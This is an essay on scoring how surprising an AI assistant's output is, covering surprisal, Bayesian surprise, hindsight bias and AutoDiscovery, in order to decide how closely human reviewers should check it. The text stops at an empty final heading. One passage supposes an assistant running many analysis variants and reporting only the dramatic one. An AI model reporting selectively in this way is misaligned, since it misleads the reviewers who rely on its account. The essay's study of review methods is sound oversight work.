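# Measuring how surprising an AI output is: whose expectations should guide human review

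## What makes an AI output surprising, and why that calls for more checking

Language models now write code, summarise case files and analyse data far faster than people can verify the results. A reviewer still has to decide whether to accept each output or check it further, and no reviewer can check everything equally. One proposal is to check surprising outputs more carefully than unsurprising ones.

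How surprising an output is depends on the expectation it is compared with, so surprise isn't a property of the output alone, as length is. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2005) argues that any sound definition of surprise must allow the same data to surprise two observers to different degrees, and to surprise one observer today but not tomorrow.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant analyses its records and reports that a common blood-pressure drug halves falls in patients over 80. Before reading the report, one reviewer, a junior analyst with no strong view about the drug, would have given this claim a 30% chance of being true. Another, a geriatrician who has seen patients on such drugs stand up, turn dizzy and fall, would have given it 2%. A reviewer's prior is the probability they gave a claim before seeing the AI's output. The geriatrician's prior is lower,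 so the claim surprises her much more than it surprises the analyst.

Three sources besides the reviewer can supply the expectation. The first is a reference model, which is a language model, other than the assistant under review, that the reviewer trusts and uses to score how likely the assistant's output is. The second is the set of answers that the same assistant, or other models, give to the same question. Variation in meaning among one model's answers is sample disagreement, and variation among the answers of different models is ensemble disagreement. If the assistant finds a halving of falls in seven runs out of ten and no effect in the other three, the answer on the screen is less certain than it looks. The third is the assistant's training distribution, the range of text and records it learned from. If that range includes few patients over 80, the hospital's question is very different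 from the cases the assistant learned from.

Only the reviewer has an expectation in the everyday sense. The others are stand-ins that a computer can calculate, and they may differ from the reviewer's expectation and from one another. The geriatrician may be surprised by a claim even when a reference model scores it as ordinary medical prose and the assistant repeats it in all ten runs.

### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

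The best-known number for surprise comes from information theory. If an observer gives an event x the probability P(x), the surprisal of the event is the negative logarithm of that probability, in bits when the base is 2:

$$\text{surprisal}(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a fair six-sided die landing on a particular face has about 2.6 bits. The surprisals of independent events add up. If the claim about falls turns out to be true, its surprisal is 1.7 bits for the analyst and 5.6 bits for the geriatrician.

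Surprisal depends on one number, the probability of what occurred. Itti and Baldi wanted to measure what an observation does to the observer. In their account the observer has a range of hypotheses M about the world and gives each a prior probability P(M). New data D turn these, by Bayes' theorem, into updated or posterior probabilities P(M|D). The surprise of the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the posterior and the prior. For a countable set of hypotheses it is a sum:

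$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Bayesian surprise measures how much data change the probabilities an observer assigns to a set of hypotheses, so data that change none of them have zero surprise. Itti and Baldi proposed a unit, the "wow", for a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis.

The two formulas give different results for a television screen full of static. Any particular pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so every frame has very high surprisal. A viewer who turns on the set and finds static may well be surprised, but after a moment she learns nothing new from the dots. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses this "snow-screen paradox" and attributes it to surprisal itself, which captures how predictable a stimulus is, not how useful or relevant it is. In the journal version of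 their paper, Itti and Baldi (2009) go further, saying that an observation yields surprise only if it substantially changes the observer's beliefs, no matter how rare it is.

Itti and Baldi had some evidence that surprise attracts people's attention. Eight people watched a selection from 50 video clips, about 25 minutes of street scenes, video games and television, while a camera tracked their eyes. Itti and Baldi computed the Bayesian surprise of each patch of the picture and compared it with where the viewers looked. About 72% of gaze shifts landed on places more surprising than average, rising to 84% when all four viewers of a clip chose the same target. Surprise predicted gaze best of the six metrics they tried, nearly 20% better than the next best, which relied on outliers. But they calculated surprise using a simple statistical model of image patches, not the viewers' own beliefs about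 what they were watching. The experiment supports the formula as an account of attention, but a reviewer needs to find mistakes, and a spot that draws the eye may not contain one.

### A failed prediction and a changed belief

Researchers have proposed many more formulas than these two. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, wrote out 18 definitions in a common notation to find out which ones really differ. They come from ten underlying measures, eight of which have two versions that differ in how the observer allows for sudden changes in the world. In the paper's opening example, the forecast was for sunshine, but in the morning the street is covered in fresh snow. You may be surprised because your prediction failed, or because you now have to trust the forecast less.

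Modirshanechi and colleagues sort definitions of surprise into four categories. Prediction surprise, which includes surprisal, measures the mismatch between what the observer predicted and what occurred. Change-point detection surprise measures how strongly an observation suggests that the world has changed, so that old experience no longer applies. Confidence-corrected surprise explicitly accounts for how confident the observer was. Information-gain surprise, of which Bayesian surprise is the main example, measures how much the observer's belief changed. Modirshanechi and colleagues keep earlier writers' simpler division as the top level of their scheme, where "puzzlement" covers the first three categories and "enlightenment" covers the last.

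Two measures of surprise differ only cosmetically if one always rises when the other does, because they then rank all events identically and no experiment can distinguish them. For example, a reviewer who sorts outputs by surprisal gets the same queue as one who sorts by the simpler score 1 − P(x). Surprisal and Bayesian surprise, however, can rank outputs differently. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that, when the world undergoes no sudden changes, the Bayesian surprise of an observation equals its average surprisal across the hypotheses, weighted by the observer's prior, minus the surprisal it actually had. If the observation is about equally unlikely under every hypothesis, the two terms nearly cancel and its Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

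Itti and Baldi make the same point with an outlier that is very improbable under a hypothesis and equally improbable under its only rival. An outlier detector would flag it, but attending to it would be a waste because it doesn't help anyone choose between the hypotheses. Similarly, when the assistant uses an odd word for "fall", the geriatrician learns nothing about the drug, because the wording is improbable whether or not the drug works.

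(The two papers run the divergence in opposite directions. Itti and Baldi average over the posterior, Modirshanechi and colleagues over the prior, and since the divergence is not symmetric the numbers differ. Anyone who compares published scores of "Bayesian surprise" should look which way round they go.)

Surprise also depends on how committed the observer is to a belief. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One thinks candidate 1 will probably get the job and gives candidate 2 a 25% chance. Another has no idea and no interest, and gives each candidate a 25% chance. When candidate 2 gets the job, the surprisal is the same for both, but the colleague with a favourite is more surprised. The paper's measure of surprise therefore increases with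 the difference between the observer's current belief and the belief that someone with no prior opinion would form from the same evidence.

### Why improbable outputs are often unsurprising

Suppose the hospital's assistant draws a random 20-digit number to label a data file. Each possible number has a probability of one in a hundred billion billion, which is 66 bits of surprisal, more than ten times that of the claim about falls for the geriatrician. Nobody would check the number for that reason. In an everyday example from Faraji and colleagues, you park at a shopping mall next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. Parking next to that exact car was very unlikely, but you had no expectation for it to violate.

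Philosophers have long asked what, besides improbability, makes an event surprising. *A Surprise for Horwich* (Harker, 2012) reports Paul Horwich's answer that the event must also be more probable under some alternative set of background assumptions that is not itself wildly improbable. Harker agrees that improbability is necessary and not sufficient, but thinks Horwich's condition misses important features of surprise. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, offer a similar psychological model in which a surprising observation undermines the model a person was using and suggests a different cause. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, reject the search for a purely epistemic condition. They argue that a fact is surprising to someone to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to that person, and that the significance can be personal,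 moral or aesthetic as well as epistemic.

Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with a coin that lands heads 92 times in a row. Guildenstern persuades himself that this should surprise no one, since each toss was as likely to land heads as tails, and *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* argues that he is right. Any other exact sequence of 92 tosses of a fair coin is just as improbable. But a reviewer can want to check the coin without settling what "surprising" means. Someone who had given a two-headed coin a chance of one in a million would, after 92 heads, be almost certain that the coin was two-headed, whereas a mix of heads and tails would rule that out.

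Horwich's condition is the useful one for review, even if Harker is right that it fails as a definition. The reviewer needs to know whether a realistic fault would have made the output likely, and can use Bayes' rule to quantify this.

### The case for checking, from Bayes' rule

Suppose that the assistant, faced with a claim like the one about falls, reports it 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. The ratio of these two rates, 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, is the likelihood ratio of the report. It is the factor by which the report should multiply the odds on the claim:

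$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The analyst's 30% equals odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 8.1, which is a probability of 89%. The geriatrician's 2% equals odds of 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.020, and multiplying by 19 gives odds of 0.39, which is a probability of 28%.

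Counting cases shows why her result is so low for such a reliable assistant. Of 10,000 claims that each warrant a prior of 2%, 200 are true, and the assistant reports 190 of them. The other 9,800 are false, and it reports 490 of those. The reviewer therefore sees 680 reports, of which 190, or 28%, are true. The assistant is no less accurate than before, but false claims outnumber true ones by 49 to 1, so even its small error rate produces more false reports than true ones.

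Suppose the hospital requires 95% confidence, or odds of 19, before it acts. The analyst's odds are 8.1, so he needs an independent check that supports the claim with a likelihood ratio of 19 / 8.1, or about 2.3. The geriatrician's odds are 0.39, so she needs a ratio of 49. A check that passes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones would be enough for the analyst, such as a colleague's quick look at the method. The geriatrician needs a check that passes 98% of true claims and only 2% of false ones, perhaps a fresh analysis of another hospital's records, or two separate checks with a likelihood ratio of 7 each, since the ratios of independent checks multiply. Independence matters because, if a miscoded column produced the result, a second analysis of the same column will confirm it.

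More surprising outputs call for stronger checks. If the assistant's reliability and the required confidence are fixed, halving a claim's small prior roughly doubles the required strength of the check. Each extra bit of surprisal therefore requires about one more bit of evidence.

It matters which kind of surprise the reviewer measures. The table works out several kinds for the two reviewers. The surprisal of the report uses the probability each reviewer would have given to the assistant reporting the claim, whether or not the claim was true. That probability is 32% for the analyst and 6.8% for the geriatrician.

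| | Analyst | Geriatrician |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 2% |
| Surprisal of the claim, if true | 1.7 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Surprisal of the report | 1.6 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Bayesian surprise of the report (Itti and Baldi's direction) | 1.1 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Confidence-corrected surprise of the report | 2.2 bits | 4.1 bits |
| Probability after the report | 89% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% | 2.3 | 49 |

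Bayesian surprise ranks the two reviewers in the opposite order from the other measures. The analyst's belief moved a long way, from 30% to 89%, so he has little checking left to do. The geriatrician's belief moved less, and it would still have to move most of the way for her to accept the claim. (Averaging over the prior instead gives 1.4 and 0.4 bits, the same order.) A reviewer who had practically ruled the claim out would show almost no Bayesian surprise. The size of the belief change that a report has already produced is therefore a poor guide to how hard to check it. A better guide is the change that outright acceptance would require. If a reviewer became certain of the claim, Itti and Baldi's formula would reduce to the claim's surprisal, and the two measures would agree again.

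Bayes' rule also shows why a 20-digit number doesn't need extra checking just because it has a low prior. Suppose the assistant copies such a number from a file, correctly 95% of the time, and otherwise produces some other number at random. The prior for any particular number is tiny, but so is the chance of producing that number by mistake, because the errors are spread over all the alternatives. The two cancel, and the reviewer should still be 95% confident that the number is correct. Twenty zeros would need more checking, because software that fails often returns zeros. A low prior calls for more checking when an error could easily have produced the same output, as is usually the case with a yes-or-no claim about a drug.

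### What the argument takes for granted

The geriatrician's 2% needs a basis. If claims of this kind turn out true one time in ten, the report should leave her at 68%, and she needs a check with a likelihood ratio of 9, not 49. The analyst's position is more worrying, because his check is light only because he knows little about the drug, not because any evidence favours the claim. The arithmetic therefore requires the least checking from the reviewer who is least able to spot a mistake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether AI agents update their beliefs as the evidence warrants, avoids this problem by giving all the agents the same externally fixed prior, since a rational posterior is only well defined relative to a prior. It suggests that in practice the existing literature could supply one. A hospital could try the same, but reviewers mostly bring their own priors,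 and whether their surprise picks out errors has to be tested empirically.

The reviewer also has to know the assistant's error rates for this sort of claim, not just its average across all tasks. If it reports 20% of false claims as true instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 4.75, and the analyst ends at 67% and the geriatrician at 9%. In practice the rates are uncertain, so a surprising report changes the reviewer's view of the assistant as well as of the drug. Suppose the 5% rate normally holds, but each reviewer allows a 10% chance that something has gone wrong on this data set and the assistant is reporting half of all claims as true, whether or not they are. After reading the report, the analyst should raise that 10% to 15%. The geriatrician should raise it to 45%, which leaves her with a probability of 16% for the claim itself instead of 28%. Her sensible next step may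 be to test the assistant on a claim whose answer she already knows.

Finally, the calculation holds only if nobody picked the claim because it was striking. The 5% false-report rate describes one analysis of one claim. If the assistant tried 20 independent variants, with different age limits, follow-up periods and definitions of a fall, and reported whichever gave a dramatic result, the false-report rate would rise to 64%. The likelihood ratio would then be at most about 1.6. The analyst would end at 40% and the geriatrician at 3%, and neither could tell from the report alone that anything was wrong.

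*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches for scientific hypotheses by Bayesian surprise. For each hypothesis, the system asks a language model several times whether it is true, tests it on data, then asks again with the results included. The counts of yes and no answers give a prior and a posterior distribution, and the search favours hypotheses for which the two are far apart. Surprise is therefore measured against the language model's expectations, and a geriatrician may already know a result that gets a high surprise score. A coding error that makes a drug's effect look dramatic can also shift the model's answers as much as a real effect would, so the search can bring up errors along with discoveries.

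Expectations also go out of date. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) criticises *AutoDiscovery* for measuring every hypothesis against a fixed prior, when each observation ought to change what counts as surprising later. With a fixed prior, variations on an earlier finding count as new discoveries, and the search returns to areas it has already explored. Human reviewers can make the same mistake. Once the geriatrician has checked and accepted the claim about falls, they should no longer start from a 2% prior when judging a further claim that the drug reduces hip fractures.

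These calculations leave out the consequences of a reviewer's mistake. Baras and Na'aman build significance into surprise itself, which may be right for the emotion. For deciding what to check, it is better to keep the two separate, because the prior determines how probable the claim is after the report, while the stakes determine how probable it has to be before anyone acts on it. The 95% threshold fits a case in which acting on a false claim does 19 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. If the claim will only go on a list of ideas for future research, even odds may be enough, and then the analyst can accept it without a check, while the geriatrician needs one with a likelihood ratio of 2.6. If the hospital means to change prescriptions for every patient over 80 and wants 99%, the analyst needs a check with a likelihood ratio of 12 and the geriatrician needs one of 255. An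 unsurprising output can also need checking. If a reviewer gave a routine dose a 90% chance of being right, the assistant's confirmation raises that to 99.4%. But if a wrong dose could kill and she therefore wants 99.9%, she still needs a check with a likelihood ratio of about 6.

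## Comparing an output with what the reviewer expected

The most direct way to measure how much an output surprises a reviewer is to ask what they expect before they see it. Someone tells the reviewer what question the assistant is working on, and the reviewer gives each possible answer a probability. The software then shows the output, and the score is the surprisal of its answer under those probabilities.

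At the hospital, the question might be how the blood-pressure drug affects falls in patients over 80. Suppose the two reviewers fill in a form with four possible answers. The table gives the probability each reviewer assigned to each answer, with the surprisal in brackets.

| Effect on the number of falls | Analyst | Geriatrician |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% or more | 20% (2.3 bits) | 60% (0.7 bits) |
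| Changes by less than 10% | 30% (1.7 bits) | 30% (1.7 bits) |
| Drops by 10% to 40% | 20% (2.3 bits) | 8% (3.6 bits) |
| Drops by more than 40% | 30% (1.7 bits) | 2% (5.6 bits) |

The assistant's report that the drug halves falls belongs in the last row, so it scores 1.7 bits for the analyst and 5.6 bits for the geriatrician. If the hospital checked every report that scored above 3 bits, the geriatrician would send this one for checking and the analyst would not. If the assistant had reported a rise in falls, the analyst would have been more surprised than the geriatrician.

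Someone who hasn't seen the output should write the form's options, because a form that asked only whether the drug halves falls would let the reviewer guess what the assistant had found. Scores are comparable only between forms of similar detail, since splitting an option into two equally likely halves adds one bit to the score of each. If a reviewer enters 0% for an answer that comes up, the score is infinite. A minimum of 1% would cap it at 6.6 bits.

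### Why the reviewer has to answer first

A simpler method is to show people the output and ask whether it surprised them. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) did this with facts, asking 106 people recruited online whether each fact was surprising and whether they had already known it. When participants claimed to know a fact, their odds of calling it surprising were about 60 times lower. One fact was that *People* magazine had named Sandra Bullock its "Most Beautiful Woman" in 2015, and a participant who was not surprised explained that "She is obviously beautiful". This explains why the participant found the choice sensible, but doesn't show that they would have predicted it. Because participants answered both questions after reading the fact, the study cannot distinguish people who would have expected it from those who found it obvious only once they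 had read it.

The classic evidence that these are different comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes in light of the passage. One group read only the passage. For the other four groups, the passage ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four read something false.

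Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The surprisal of a British victory therefore fell from 1.6 bits to 0.8. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who didn't know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The pattern held whether or not the stated outcome was true, so a false report from an AI can come to seem as expected to a reviewer as a true one.

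Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a change in odds. On average, reading that an outcome had happened multiplied its odds by 1.96, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5, and the factor tended to be larger for the outcomes that had seemed less likely. If the geriatrician read the report first and her odds doubled in this way, she would remember her prior as 3.8% instead of 2%, and the claim would score 4.7 bits instead of 5.6. With a factor of 3.5 it would score 3.9. (This stretches Fischhoff's data a little, since his least likely outcome started at 6%.)

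A second experiment tested whether people can undo the effect. Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated the stated outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told. The effect was slightly smaller than in the first experiment, but that decrease could have been chance. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess the answers of students who didn't, and the difference was 8.7 points. So a colleague who has read the report is not a good judge of what someone else would have expected either.

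Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant people found the evidence. The passage on the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read that the British had won rated this detail 5.8, against 4.3 for students who knew no outcome and 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff argues that people fit the outcome into what they already know about the event as soon as they hear it, and cannot easily take it out again. A reviewer who reads the assistant's conclusion before its methods may be too easily persuaded by the methods.

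Reviewers' memory of what they expected can't replace a written record. Fischhoff describes an earlier study in which, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest. Their original estimates were overconfident about what wouldn't happen, since too many of the events they considered nearly or completely impossible did occur. But almost none of the events they remembered considering that unlikely had occurred.

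Some change in the estimate is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, the next ball is as likely to be blue as red. If it is blue, the probability of blue should rise above 50%. The assistant's report is likewise some evidence that the drug halves falls, but the likelihood ratio of 19 already accounts for it. If the report has also raised the prior, the reviewer counts it twice. Starting from 3.8% instead of 2%, the geriatrician would end at 43% instead of 28%, and would think a check with a likelihood ratio of 25 was enough when she needs one with a ratio of 49.

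The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 people, successfully repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore what they knew. Two failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025, who concluded that the original result replicates poorly. The arithmetic above is therefore best read as an illustration of what hindsight could do to a score. The case for recording expectations first does not depend on the exact size, since doing so takes little more effort than asking the same question afterwards.

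Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is unlikely to work as an alternative to a written prior. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which has examined how hindsight distorts evaluations of intelligence reports, says that psychologists briefed experimental subjects on such biases and encouraged them to compensate, but the subjects could not. Experts may be no less prone to the bias. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, argues that people underestimate surprise most in the fields they understand, because there they can most easily fit a new finding into what they know. If that is right, the geriatrician needs a written prior more than the analyst does, though the essay offers an argument and no measurements.

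### Forecasting research results

Scientists have the same problem with their audiences. Slovic and Fischhoff observed in 1977 that laypeople judge whether a study was informative by asking whether its results surprised them. Someone who already knows the results may then call them predictable and conclude that the study wasn't worth doing. Slovic and Fischhoff found hindsight bias when people considered the results of experiments, too. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records one replication, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people. It succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The replication tested judgments about the future, so learning one result seems to distort what people expect next as well as what they think they expected before.

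The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in 2019 that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them. Readers could then compare the results with what people had expected, and a finding of no effect would be worth publishing if most forecasters had predicted a large one.

A hospital could borrow this practice almost unchanged, with the assistant's analysis in place of the study, but the forecasts would serve a different purpose. Researchers collect forecasts to learn how much a result adds to what people believed, and they usually assume the result is sound. A reviewer uses the gap between the forecast and the result to decide whether to doubt the result. Fischhoff's experiments and the work on forecasting support asking for expectations early, but they don't test whether outputs that surprise reviewers are more often wrong.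 That depends on how accurate the reviewers' expectations are, which differs between novices and experts.

### What it costs to ask

The human study in *AutoDiscovery*, a system that searches for hypotheses by Bayesian surprise, gives a rough estimate of the time needed to record an expectation. Raters took a median of 20 minutes to read about a data set and answer four questions on each of 20 hypotheses, including how strongly they believed it. That is a minute per hypothesis, or about 28 cents at the study's hourly rate of $16.68, though a geriatrician would cost more. One search tests 500 hypotheses, so at a minute each, one person would need over eight hours to record an expectation for all of them.

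Whether a minute is too long depends on the alternative. A fresh analysis of another hospital's records could take days, so it is worth spending a minute to decide whether to order one. But if the assistant has drafted a two-line email, the reviewer can check it faster than they can write down what they expected.

A more serious difficulty is that many outputs answer a question nobody asked. If the hospital gives the assistant its records and requests anything of interest, the assistant might report a link between falls and the day of the week, which no form could have listed in advance. One solution is for a second person, or a program, to read the output first and turn each finding into a neutral question with the answer hidden, such as "On which days, if any, do patients over 80 fall more often?" The reviewer answers before reading the output. The question still reveals that something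 about days of the week was worth reporting, so it would help to mix in questions on which the assistant found nothing. This method doesn't work for a long piece of code or an essay, because there is no sensible list of alternatives. A reviewer can instead record coarse expectations, for instance that fixing a billing error should change one file and leave patient records alone, and treat any breach as a surprise. This catches large departures from what the reviewer expected but misses smaller errors, such as a wrong sign in the right file.

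Some reviewers have no view. If the analyst knew nothing about the drug and split his probabilities evenly across the form's four rows, every possible report would score 2 bits. With eight rows, every report would score 3 bits. The score would depend only on the number of rows. The raters in the *AutoDiscovery* study used a slider from 0 for false to 1 for true, with "unsure" at 0.5, so a rater who had weighed strong evidence on both sides would have given the same answer as one who had never heard of the subject. A better form would include a "no view" box. If a reviewer ticks it, the output should go to another reviewer or another measure, because the lack of an expectation is no reason to trust the output.

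### Asking a language model instead

Chhibber and colleagues tested an algorithm that estimates people's surprise without asking them, by comparing Wikipedia articles. It gives a fact a high score if an article is very different from others in its category and the category itself is fairly coherent. The scores correlated weakly with participants' average surprise, at 0.27. Adding a measure of how familiar the terms were, based on Google search counts, raised the correlation to 0.33.

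You can ask a language model thousands of times whether a claim is true, and *AutoDiscovery* bases its measure of surprise on such answers. Before each experiment, the system shows the model only the hypothesis and asks whether it is true or false. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it asks 30 times, and the answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. After the experiment, it asks another 30 times with the results in the prompt.

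The prior and the posterior are both Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1, here the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Two numbers define each one, and they behave like tallies of votes for and against. The system starts with one vote on each side. If *k* of the *n* answers before the experiment are "true", and *m* of the *n* answers after it, then

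$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k), \qquad \text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1+k+m,\; 1+2n-k-m)$$

The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters. Suppose each round has 10 answers, with 8 "true" before the experiment and 1 after it. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 10/22, or 0.45. The divergence between the two distributions, in Itti and Baldi's direction, is 3.5 bits.

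The system counts a surprise when the mean reaches or crosses 0.5. This happens in the example, where the model went from leaning towards the hypothesis to leaning slightly against it. If the model favoured a hypothesis at first, there is a surprise when at most half of all the answers in the two rounds are "true". The table shows how the rule applies with 10 answers per round.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Counts as a surprise? |
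|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | No |

In the last row, the model was unanimous before the experiment and nearly unanimous the other way afterwards, but the system oddly records nothing, even though it counts a shift from six votes to four in full. A February 2026 revision replaced the yes-or-no count with a continuous score based on how far the mean moves. The stated reason is that many hypotheses lie near the boundary, and a hard threshold discards the information they could provide.

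The rule behaves like this because it pools the votes from both rounds. Pooling is needed because the second-round answers alone may not reflect the model's prior belief. GPT-4o's mean belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan was initially 0.96. When the researchers added 25 statements for the claim and 25 against it to the prompt, the model's answers averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior. Pooling the two rounds gave 0.74. This is only one hypothesis, but if it is typical, a model's answers after it has read an output are an even less reliable guide to its earlier expectation than the recollections of Fischhoff's students were to theirs. Anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for the reviewer should collect its answers before adding the output to the prompt.

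The revision also changed the answers the model can give. When a model can answer only "true" or "false", one that leans moderately one way may give that answer too consistently. *AutoDiscovery* made this worse by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, because any temperature below 1 exaggerates a model's preference for its likelier answer. At 0.7, a 75% chance of "true" becomes 83%. The model now chooses between five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and can also decline to comment. If it often declines, the distribution stays wide, which distinguishes ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. The human raters' slider did not make this distinction.

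### Whether the model's surprises surprise people

A reviewer needs to know whether people would share the model's expectations. In the human study, three raters judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four data sets. The raters were recruited online and had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. Raters reported how much they believed each hypothesis but not whether they were surprised, so a surprise here seems to mean that the evidence went against the rater's stated belief. If so, the study followed the procedure at the start of this section, with the expectation recorded first.

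The 1,620 hypotheses came from four kinds of search, which differed in what the system was rewarded for finding. The best-known result covers only the somewhat over 500 hypotheses found by searching for Bayesian surprise. Of these, 67% surprised people, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 71%. People were surprised by 11% of the hypotheses when the system instead searched for ones the model labeled surprising when asked, 15% when it searched for ones the model labeled interesting, and 21% for ones labeled useful.

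The gap between 67% and 11% is the most useful finding for anyone designing a review process. Asking a language model what is true before and after the evidence, then computing the difference, was a much better guide to what surprises people than asking it whether something is surprising, which was a poor guide. People found the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting, with ratings from 0.73 to 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the gap isn't explained by one search producing better material.

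Raters also stated how familiar they were with the data set and its field. The model's surprises, as measured by Bayesian surprise, also surprised raters at similar rates whatever their familiarity: 0.64 at low, 0.66 at medium and 0.62 at high. But the overall rate of 0.67 is higher than all three, which an ordinary average of the groups could not be. This may be because the three raters' answers were combined before the overall rate was calculated. Until that is clear, the overall rate is best reported as "roughly two-thirds".

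The study leaves out some comparisons that matter for review. It included no laypeople, and its "domain experts" were not necessarily experts in the domain, because *AutoDiscovery*'s data sets include economics and behavioural science, and a master's degree in engineering gives no special insight into either. The 67% also covers only hypotheses that had already surprised the model, so it measures how often people share the model's surprise. It doesn't measure how many claims would surprise a geriatrician but not the model, which are the dangerous ones for a hospital that relies on the model to decide what she reviews.

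One reason to expect such cases is that most of the model's surprises came from hypotheses it rated as likely before the experiment and unlikely after it. A model that tends to rate plausible-sounding hypotheses as likely will be surprised mainly by reports of no effect. It might well rate it as plausible that a blood-pressure drug reduces falls, and the report that alarmed the geriatrician would then get a low score.

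The study also does not show that surprising results are wrong. Two annotators from the research team checked 175 experiments on one data set and judged that the code implemented the plan faithfully in 98% of them. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the sample came from all the experiments, and faults may well be more common among the surprising ones.

### Keeping expectations current

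*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, published in June 2026, measured how much difference *AutoDiscovery*'s fixed prior makes. It used runs of 200 hypotheses in five fields, took the beliefs from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and counted a surprise when the mean belief moved by at least 0.3. The model gave three sets of answers for each hypothesis, one with no context, one with the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, and one with the result of the experiment itself.

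A run produced an average of 85 surprises with the fixed prior and 32 fewer with the updated prior, a net drop of 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared because earlier findings had already moved the model towards the result, while new surprises appeared equal to 16% of the original number. The paper treats the new ones as cases where earlier evidence misled the model. These could be the most valuable surprises for a reviewer, because when a result looks ordinary on its own but conflicts with earlier findings, at least one of the two needs another look.

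Giving the model the entire history removed fewer surprises per run (28 instead of 32) and, in longer runs, used more than eight times as much text. Human reviewers have little patience for long histories, so it is probably best to show them a short list of the most relevant earlier findings before the form.

Experts in neuroscience and social science also assessed about 50 hypotheses in each field, and revised their beliefs in about half the cases after seeing the five most similar earlier findings. Of the hypotheses that had surprised the model, they judged that earlier results already bore on 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The paper's introduction describes these hypotheses as "substantially implied" by earlier discoveries, but its account of the study makes the weaker claim that the earlier evidence would be informative. The appendix meant to describe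 the study is still a placeholder. With so few cases, the true share in either field could be below 20% or above 40%. Still, the experts' answers, like the model's, suggest that a fair part of what a fixed prior counts as surprising could have been expected from earlier findings.

For the hospital, this means asking reviewers for their probabilities again after each important finding. Suppose the geriatrician thinks there is a 60% chance that the drug reduces hip fractures if it halves falls, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. She initially gives the claim about falls a probability of 2%, so her prior for the claim about fractures is 2.2%, or 5.5 bits. Reading the report on falls raises her probability for that claim to 28%, which should raise her prior for fractures to 18%, or 2.5 bits. Once a check has raised her probability for falls to 95%, her prior for fractures should be 57%, and a report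 that the drug reduces fractures would score only 0.8 bits. If she still used the form she filled in at the start, she would spend days checking a claim she now has good reason to expect.

Updating reviewers' expectations can also hide errors. If a miscoded column produced the falls result and the check missed it, the same column may produce the fractures result, which would now pass at 0.8 bits because of the first mistake. The hospital should therefore fully update these expectations only for findings that have passed an independent check, and record which expectations rest on the assistant's earlier work. Then, if the falls result is withdrawn, someone can find the claims it made look unsurprising and recheck them.

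## Scoring an output by its likelihood under a trusted reference model

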